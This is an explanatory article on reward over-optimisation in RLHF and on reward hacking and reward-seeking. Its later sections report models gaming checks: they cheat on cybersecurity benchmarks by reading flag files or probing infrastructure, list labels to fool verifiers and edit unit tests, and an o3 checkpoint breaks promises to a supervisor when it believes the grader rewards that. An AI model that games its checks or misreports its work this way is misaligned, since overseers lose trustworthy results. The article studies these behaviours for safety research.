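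They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. With a standard β of 0.05 and one epoch, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. After four epochs, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β reduced to 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. So χPO was much less sensitive to a badly chosen setting, but it hardly improved on the best DPO result. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because the same β keeps it closer to the starting model.

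The guarantee covers errors caused by too few comparisons. It assumes the judges choose according to the true reward, apart from random variation, so it does not cover errors that arise when they prefer flattery or cannot check the facts.

### Limiting where an agent ends up

When an agent acts many times, small changes in behaviour can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated system that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but it left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The team therefore penalised differences between the states that the new policy and the starting policy visit. Nobody can calculate these differences directly, so the team estimated them by training a second network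 to tell the two policies' states apart.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the true reward. If $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Best-of-n sampling with normally distributed scores shows how conservative the bound is. If $r$ is 0.8, the best of 10 samples has an average proxy gain of 1.54 and a chi-squared divergence of 4.3, so the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.37. The best of 100 samples has an average proxy gain of 2.51 but a divergence of 49, so the bound no longer rules out a loss. If the true reward were also normal, the actual gains would be about 1.2 for 10 samples and 2.0 for 100.

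Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, including a game in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength they tried.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
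| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. But in the glucose and pandemic simulations, penalising actions alone gave little or no improvement over the starting policy, and penalising states as well did better. In RLHF with a single reply to each prompt, these two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but the distinction should matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. The small advantage of chi-squared over KL in the single-reply setting is within the variation between runs.

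The comparison makes all the penalties look better than they are, because the team used the true reward to choose the best strength for each. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of human judgements or guess it.

### Choosing when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often stopping early is necessary. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. In the rest, stopping early would not have helped. The 19.3% figure depends on how the team generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the risk for language models.

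Their stopping rule treats each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, located by how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction in the same space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. When a policy trained on the proxy reward reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, so its path bends away from the proxy's direction. The true reward begins to fall once the path is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. If the developer knows that the two rewards are at most 30 degrees apart, the true reward cannot fall while the path stays within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction.

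Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule avoids any fall in the true reward. But the rule has to be safe for every possible true reward function within the permitted angle, so it can stop training while the actual true reward is still rising. Nobody knows how to bound that angle for a chatbot, where the states are all possible texts.

Best-of-n sampling has only one setting, the number of samples n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses n using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The developer can reuse these responses to estimate the result for any n, without collecting new judgements for each value. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring response but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one.

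HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but that is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores are in the top 0.001% or between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward then rises from 0.10 with one sample to 0.95 with 50, falls to 0.10 with 10,000, and rises to almost 1 with a million. The theorem does hold if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. A developer can check this roughly on the scored responses, but only up to the highest scores in the sample.

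## Making the learned reward harder to exploit

KL and chi-squared penalties limit how far a policy can exploit errors in the learned reward, but they don't correct those errors. Developers can also change the reward itself. They can combine several reward models, collect labels on the new policy's responses, discount scores that look fragile, or train the reward model on written comments rather than just choices between responses. These methods remove different kinds of error, but none of them corrects mistakes made by the judges who provide the feedback.

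### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on identical comparisons. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the training examples. During optimisation, all five score each response, and a formula combines their scores into one reward. The team tried the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

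$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The table applies these formulas to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| A bad answer that one model overrates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| A bad answer that all five overrate | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

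The mean still ranks the second answer above the first, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other two formulas rank it below the first. All three rank the third answer highest, since the models give it similar scores.

Coste and colleagues tested the formulas with open models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. Human labellers often disagree, so they also ran every test with 25% of the labels flipped. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when some were flipped. There was no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the penalised mean in either case, but there was with the plain mean when labels were flipped.

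Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious formulas reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With flipped labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when disagreement was penalised. The policy had evidently been moving towards responses that some models scored too highly, and the penalty discouraged this.

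### Errors that the models share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between models. If each model's error has variance τ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k models has variance

$$\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation is 0.5, five models cut the variance by 40%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is optimal for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

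Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models agree. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out human comparisons. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and overrated the responses that the others scored highest.

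Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by the largest reward models beat the starting model's 90% of the time with an ensemble from different runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single run, and 85.3% with one reward model. A still larger reward model, trained on the same human data, judged the summaries. Under reinforcement learning, this judge's scores eventually fell for many single reward models but seldom for the most varied ensembles. Scores from a second judge, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, showed more decline.

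Some exploits survived in every ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the varied ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to answers with these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

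The two studies differ mainly in their labels. The random label flips in Coste's gold-model experiments have no pattern, so they do not teach a reward model to favour lists or length, and the errors they cause depend partly on each ensemble member's seed. With human labels, all the members learn the patterns in people's preferences, so Coste's experiments were a favourable case for ensembles.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to align the reward models' zero points before combining their scores, because training on comparisons does not fix them. One model might score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the other four would have no influence. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

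### Fresh labels on the new policy's responses

If a reward model fails because its training data included no responses like the new policy's, the direct remedy is to label some of those responses. In iterated RLHF, developers sample responses from the latest policy, collect judgements of them, retrain the reward model, optimise the policy again and repeat.

The gain of βd log k that Gao and colleagues predict follows from their reinforcement learning curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gains add up to

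$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

This relies on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that α and β are constant and that distances add up. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.8. Splitting the same distance into two, three or four rounds would raise this to 3.0, 3.8 or 4.3. Each additional round adds less because the rounds get shorter. If every round covered the full distance, each would add the same amount.

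Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. Each round used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO. The reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, and the gold reward rose. For most designs, the gains became smaller after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained in every design after the fourth round.

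In its most reliable form, the experiment met neither of Gao's assumptions. Each round restarted from the starting model, so the distances could not add up, and the reward models improved, which should change β. The formula also sets no upper limit on quality, whereas a small policy may reach a point where it cannot improve further.

Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked far better than training on only the latest ones or a fixed-size mixture. But the pool grew fourfold, and Gao and colleagues had found large benefits from extra data at about this scale, so some of the advantage may come from having more labels rather than newer ones.

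Restarting the policy each round was safe but gave up the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model corrects the scores, but the policy keeps the behaviour it learned from the old ones and may no longer produce the better responses that the new scores could reinforce.

### Discounting fragile scores

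Collecting labels takes time and money, so some researchers look for evidence of unreliability in a single reward model. Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

If a reward model's last layer applies weights $w$ to the features $h_j$ of response $j$, the response's advantage over its group is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change this advantage by at most $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

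$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The algorithm samples a group of responses, scores them, computes Δ for each, and multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$ before the usual update. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 1, but one lies 2 units from the group's average features and the other 10 units. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training makes the second response less likely. The method shrinks or reverses the advantage of responses that differ from their group mostly in ways that don't affect the score. In one of the paper's tests, ε was high enough to reverse the sign of the advantage for 40% of responses.

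The table gives the percentage of outputs that a gold model preferred to a reference answer. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the 1-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others.

| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
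| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Better of two other robust methods | 47.0 | 78.3 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Advantage-sign weighting | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On the instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started. Sign weighting improved the smaller one by 11 points, while the larger one's gain of 3 points is within the variation between runs. Sign weighting clearly lost in one setting, the summaries from Qwen 1.5B. It helped most when the reward model had few comparisons, which suggests that it mostly removes errors due to scarce data. A bias learned from thousands of consistent judgements would usually produce a stable sign, so the method would not remove it.

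The extra calculation took no measurable time. The method still needs a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed with or without the weighting when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Another approach is to assume that the learned scores could be wrong by up to some total amount, and to choose the policy that performs best in the worst case. Which policy that is depends on how performance is measured. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for measuring it by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one a developer could have chosen knowing the true reward.

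Suppose that three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and that the errors across all three add up to at most 2 points.

| Policy | Chance of each response | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the scores | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has the best worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Has the least worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In the worst case for value, the response the policy gives most often loses 2 points. The safest policy then splits evenly between the top two responses, although one scored higher. Minimising regret instead keeps most of the probability on the top response. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy whenever the scores rank the responses correctly.

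A language model has too many possible responses to do this calculation exactly, so the training algorithm approximates it. It samples a group of responses, scores them, and adds a bonus to those that score highly but that the policy rarely gives. The bonus grows with the KL divergence, on the assumption that the scores become less reliable as the divergence increases. GRPO then uses the adjusted scores as usual. The bonus spreads the policy's probability over several high-scoring responses, but it doesn't correct for errors in their scores, so it may favour a rare response that the reward model has overrated.

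In tests with a policy of half a billion parameters, a larger reward model scored the outputs. In its scores, the largest improvement over the starting model was 1.43 points with the regret method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 0.79 with the worst-case value method. Quality still fell if training continued too long. The developers also used the larger model to estimate the size of the errors and tune the settings, so the method needs some trusted scores.

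Ensembles did badly in this comparison too. The version with a disagreement penalty peaked at 1.00, below ordinary training. Both 2026 comparisons were run by researchers promoting a rival method, and Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models so that the ensemble had the same total size as a single one. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that Coste's large gains would carry over to other models and tasks.

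### Bounding the score

A simpler way to reshape a reward than the regret bonus is to pass the score through a function that flattens out, such as the logistic function. This shrinks the gap between scores of 0 and 1 to 0.23, and the gap between 5 and 6 to 0.004. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then raise the odds of the higher-scoring response by a factor of 10 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. With the original scores, the factor would be about 22,000 in both cases.

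Bounding the reward with a logistic function removes most of the incentive to chase extreme scores, whether they come from real quality or from error. It does not change how responses rank, so best-of-n sampling picks the same response as before. Some training algorithms also undo the bounding. GRPO, for example, usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in a group of two responses scoring 5 and 6, the advantages are −1 and 1 with or without the logistic function.

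### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal states

A reward model normally receives only the text of a response. Huang and colleagues, who reported the apology case, also give it the policy's hidden states, which are the vectors the policy computes while processing the text. They found that these vectors were more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

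The R2M method adds a small module that combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, the algorithm pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a new comparison. It then retrains only the module and the reward model's last layer on these pairs. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores within a group, so that the policy has clearer differences to learn from.

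With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, from 32.6% to 39.4%. The answers were also about 9% shorter, so length does not explain the gain. Retraining only the last layer, without the hidden states, gave a win rate of 33.9%. With another training algorithm, the full method had a win rate of 38.2%, compared with 26.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, so the hidden states do seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

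It is less clear that R2M removes the errors that cause over-optimisation. Its new comparisons come from the reward model's own rankings, with no outside check. If the reward model scores an apology highest, the algorithm labels the apology as the preferred response and trains the reward model to prefer it more strongly. The published results compare finished policies, so they show that the reward was better overall but not how the policy would fare under much longer training.

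### Rubrics and written feedback

A comparison does not record why the judge preferred one response, but an expert who writes a paragraph about each response can explain.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests two ways of using such paragraphs. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments in the other. The grader was a copy of the policy's model, and a stronger Claude Opus model stood in for the human expert. The ceiling was the performance reached by training directly on the expert's scores, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the starting policy and it each method recovered.

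In the rubric method, a strong model reads ten responses with the expert's comments and writes a marking guide for the grader. The algorithm generates 10 or 20 guides this way and keeps the three that best match the expert's marking of other responses. It trains the policy for 50 steps, and then the expert marks 100 new responses. If the expert's scores have fallen significantly, the algorithm generates new guides based on the latest responses. Otherwise training continues.

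The other method fine-tunes the grader to reproduce the expert's full written assessment, and repeats the fine-tuning at fixed intervals using comments on the latest policy's responses.

| Grader | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on written feedback, smaller budget | about 80% | 100% |
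| Fine-tuned on written feedback, larger budget | 100% | 100% |

The smaller budget was 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more in each round. For the stories, rubrics used about 3,000 assessments in total, roughly a fiftieth of what direct training on the expert's scores needed. Rubrics helped the weaker grader but gave the stronger one no advantage over plain instructions. Most of the benefit came before the first rewrite, and new rubrics after that added little. A grader may still be unable to recognise the qualities a rubric describes.

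The written explanations mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned from comments alone did as well as one that also learned from the expert's scores, given the same number of assessments. The score-only reward model described earlier led to over-optimisation within 200 steps, despite a larger budget of assessments and fresh labels in every round. Fresh labels are therefore not enough if they contain too little information.

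The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and measured human labour in assessments rather than hours. Choosing between two stories is much faster than writing a critique of one, so the saving in human labour would be smaller than the saving in samples. Like Wolf and colleagues, the researchers also found it hard to reverse over-optimisation.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Extra computing | New judgements | Condition for success |
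|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models to train and run | None | The models make different mistakes |
| Fresh labels | A new reward model and policy run each round | Comparisons in every round | Judges can assess the new responses |
| Advantage-sign weighting | Almost none | None, except to choose settings | Wrong scores have fragile signs |
| Worst-case regret | Almost none | A sample of trusted scores | The ranking is mostly right and the size of the errors is roughly known |
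| Policy's internal states | A small module | None | The reward model usually ranks the best and worst responses correctly |
| Rubrics | Several gradings of each response | About 3,000 assessments | The grader can apply the criteria |
| Written feedback | Fine-tuning the grader in every round | Several thousand assessments or more | The grader can learn the expert's reasoning |

A developer who suspects that the reward model had too little data can start with an ensemble or sign weighting, which require no new labels for training. If the policy now produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, someone has to judge the new responses. If the judges are wrong, as they were about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, none of the methods in the table would correct the mistake.

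The tests could not have revealed such a mistake, because automatic judges supplied all the results. In the studies by Coste and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues and Ono and colleagues, the gold model that labelled the training data also judged the outcome. The expert in the written-feedback study also did both. Eisenstein and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used language models as judges. These had no part in training the reward model but may share its preferences.

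In the 2020 Reddit experiments, people judged summaries that were over-optimised against a single reward model, and in Chatbot Arena, people have voted on policies trained with different reward models. Neither project tested these remedies. A human trial could be small if the benefit is large. If people preferred the new policy's answers 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect it, while a preference of 53% would take about 2,200.

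## Do automatic checks and more capable models change the problem?

Ensembles, fresh labels and rubrics still rely on a learned model to assign the score. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use programmed checks instead, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running unit tests. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such rewards are robust against reward hacking.

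A maths checker avoids one cause of over-optimisation because it has no training data for the policy to move away from. If the correct answer is 42, it marks 41 wrong however strange the policy's working has become. As long as the known answers are right, longer training cannot lead the policy to a wrong answer that scores highly.

The check covers only the result, though. A policy may get the answer from an irrelevant pattern in the question and make up the working afterwards, and the reward doesn't discourage this. This matters a great deal to a student trying to follow the working, but hardly at all to someone who only needs the number.

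In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models doing logical reasoning tasks had to infer a general rule from labelled examples and write it down, but the verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels. Models trained with this kind of reward systematically stopped looking for rules and instead listed the labels of individual examples. Suppose the label is "yes" for 2, 4 and 8 and "no" for 3 and 7. The rule "even numbers" would pass the check, but so would the list "2, 4 and 8".

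The check is misspecified because it accepts a list that fits the given examples but is useless for any other number. The list resembles overfitting, but the policy has not memorised its training problems. It can write a list for any new problem of this kind, so it would score just as high on held-out problems. Testing each rule on examples the model had not seen would expose the lists.

### Passing without solving

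Incomplete tests do the most harm on tasks a policy rarely solves. Suppose a policy takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, and the shortcut always passes. On a task it solves properly half the time, about 2% of its passes come from the shortcut. On a task it solves properly once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% do. Training reinforces whatever passes, so on the harder task it would mostly reinforce the shortcut.

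Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the share of false passes on a cybersecurity benchmark in which models must find a hidden string called a flag. The study ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 41.5% of attempts passed, but only 26.1% passed without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the flag from the evaluation's files.

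Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not eliminate it. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and they shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model made only 23 attempts under each prompt, so a small increase could be due to chance.

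The UK's AI Security Institute found lower cheating rates on its own cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of the five models, trying to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports results that fit that view. On multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, 13 models from four developers had rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

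These benchmarks test finished models, so they show what cheating an imperfect check misses, but not whether training against such checks caused it. The experiment with logical rules is better evidence that training was the cause, because the cheating appeared in models trained against the faulty verifier.

Adding more tests may not be the best fix. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where they could easily write the expected outputs into the program or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection very little. But if a developer used such a judge in the reward, the policy would again be training against a learned grader and could learn to cheat in ways the judge misses.

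### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A policy can take a shortcut because the shortcut happened to earn high scores in training, or because the policy has worked out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is a disposition rather than a behaviour like reward hacking, and a model can have either without the other. Meinke (2026) gives an example of each combination in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

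| | Takes an unintended shortcut | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on what it thinks earns reward | Writes the expected test outputs into the program, having concluded that this will score higher | Decides against doing so, because a grader would probably catch it |
| Does not think about reward | The boat that circled the lagoon | Simply solves the coding task |

Both models in the right-hand column submit an honest program, so nobody could tell them apart by the result. They might behave differently if they thought no one was checking. In the left-hand column, the reward-seeking model is the adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

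*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, gives a real example. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it is aiming at, because the model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also a poor way to find this out. In one such test, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

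Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the team compares how often each uses feature $f$, here the comprehension:

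$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not}),$$

where $R$ is the share of programs with the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs the second party because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. The documents also never show a model acting on the grader's wishes, so imitation cannot explain a gap.

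To check the method, the team trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. The gap on list comprehensions averaged 86 percentage points for the retrained gpt-oss model, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the retrained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

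The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that produced o3's capabilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies to cover three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, all the gaps should have grown. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

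The team then tested honesty instead of coding habits. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
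|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore had little effect on its behaviour. Most of the gap came from the opposite belief, under which the model usually kept its promise even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises under both beliefs than it had originally, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

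A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed a similar change between the two checkpoints. This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it predicted would earn reward. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used.

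### No such effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its training on verifiable rewards.

The models' training may explain the difference. If reward-seeking emerges only after a lot of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 may not have had enough. This is consistent with the much smaller gap in the early o3 checkpoint than in the late one. Model families also seem to differ from the start, since the unmodified gpt-oss model already favoured the grader by 33 points and the unmodified Kimi model by only 2. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that fine-tuning gpt-oss models made them cheat more with types of exploit left out of that training, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat.

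The measurement may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the set-up was poor. A model may recall a planted belief when asked about it directly but not while writing code. The Olmo experiment trained adapters (small sets of extra weights), while the o3 experiment retrained the whole model. That difference is unlikely to explain the different results on its own, because adapters worked for gpt-oss.

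*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning and became one of the most misaligned models in the study. Researchers could apply the belief test to an Olmo model deliberately trained to cheat. If the gap grew in that model, that would show the test works on Olmo, and the null result would be strong evidence that ordinary training had not made Olmo 3 seek reward.

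### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The simplest such pressure follows from the formula used earlier for the robot that opened the wrong drawer. If a share $p$ of responses has some trait, then

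$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big(\text{average score with the trait} - \text{average score without it}\big).$$

A trait spreads if responses that have it score better, even if the trait does not cause the higher score. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because $p$ is then close to zero.

This formula covers one task at a time, but training a real model on one task also changes its behaviour on others. The framework predicts that this affects reward-seeking. With a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work in only one.

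Suppose, for illustration, that a trick specific to one environment starts out a hundredth as common as solving the task normally, and reward-seeking starts out a ten-thousandth as common. When they work, both score better than the normal solution by the same margin. If a strategy has this advantage throughout training, its odds relative to the normal solution grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With ten environments, each trick has the advantage in only a tenth of the training, so its odds grow by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

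| Share of responses after training | One environment | Ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Normal solution | 0.4% | 31% |
| Trick specific to the environment | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Reward-seeking | 1.0% | 68% |

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary where this happens is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

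The example assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly from one environment to the next and that it earns more than honest work. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the graders. If every check were accurate and complete, a model would earn nothing extra by thinking about the grader, and varied training would favour general problem-solving skills as strongly as reward-seeking. However, this training would not remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model that predicted its graders correctly would score as well as an honest one. Better checks therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking but do not create pressure against it.

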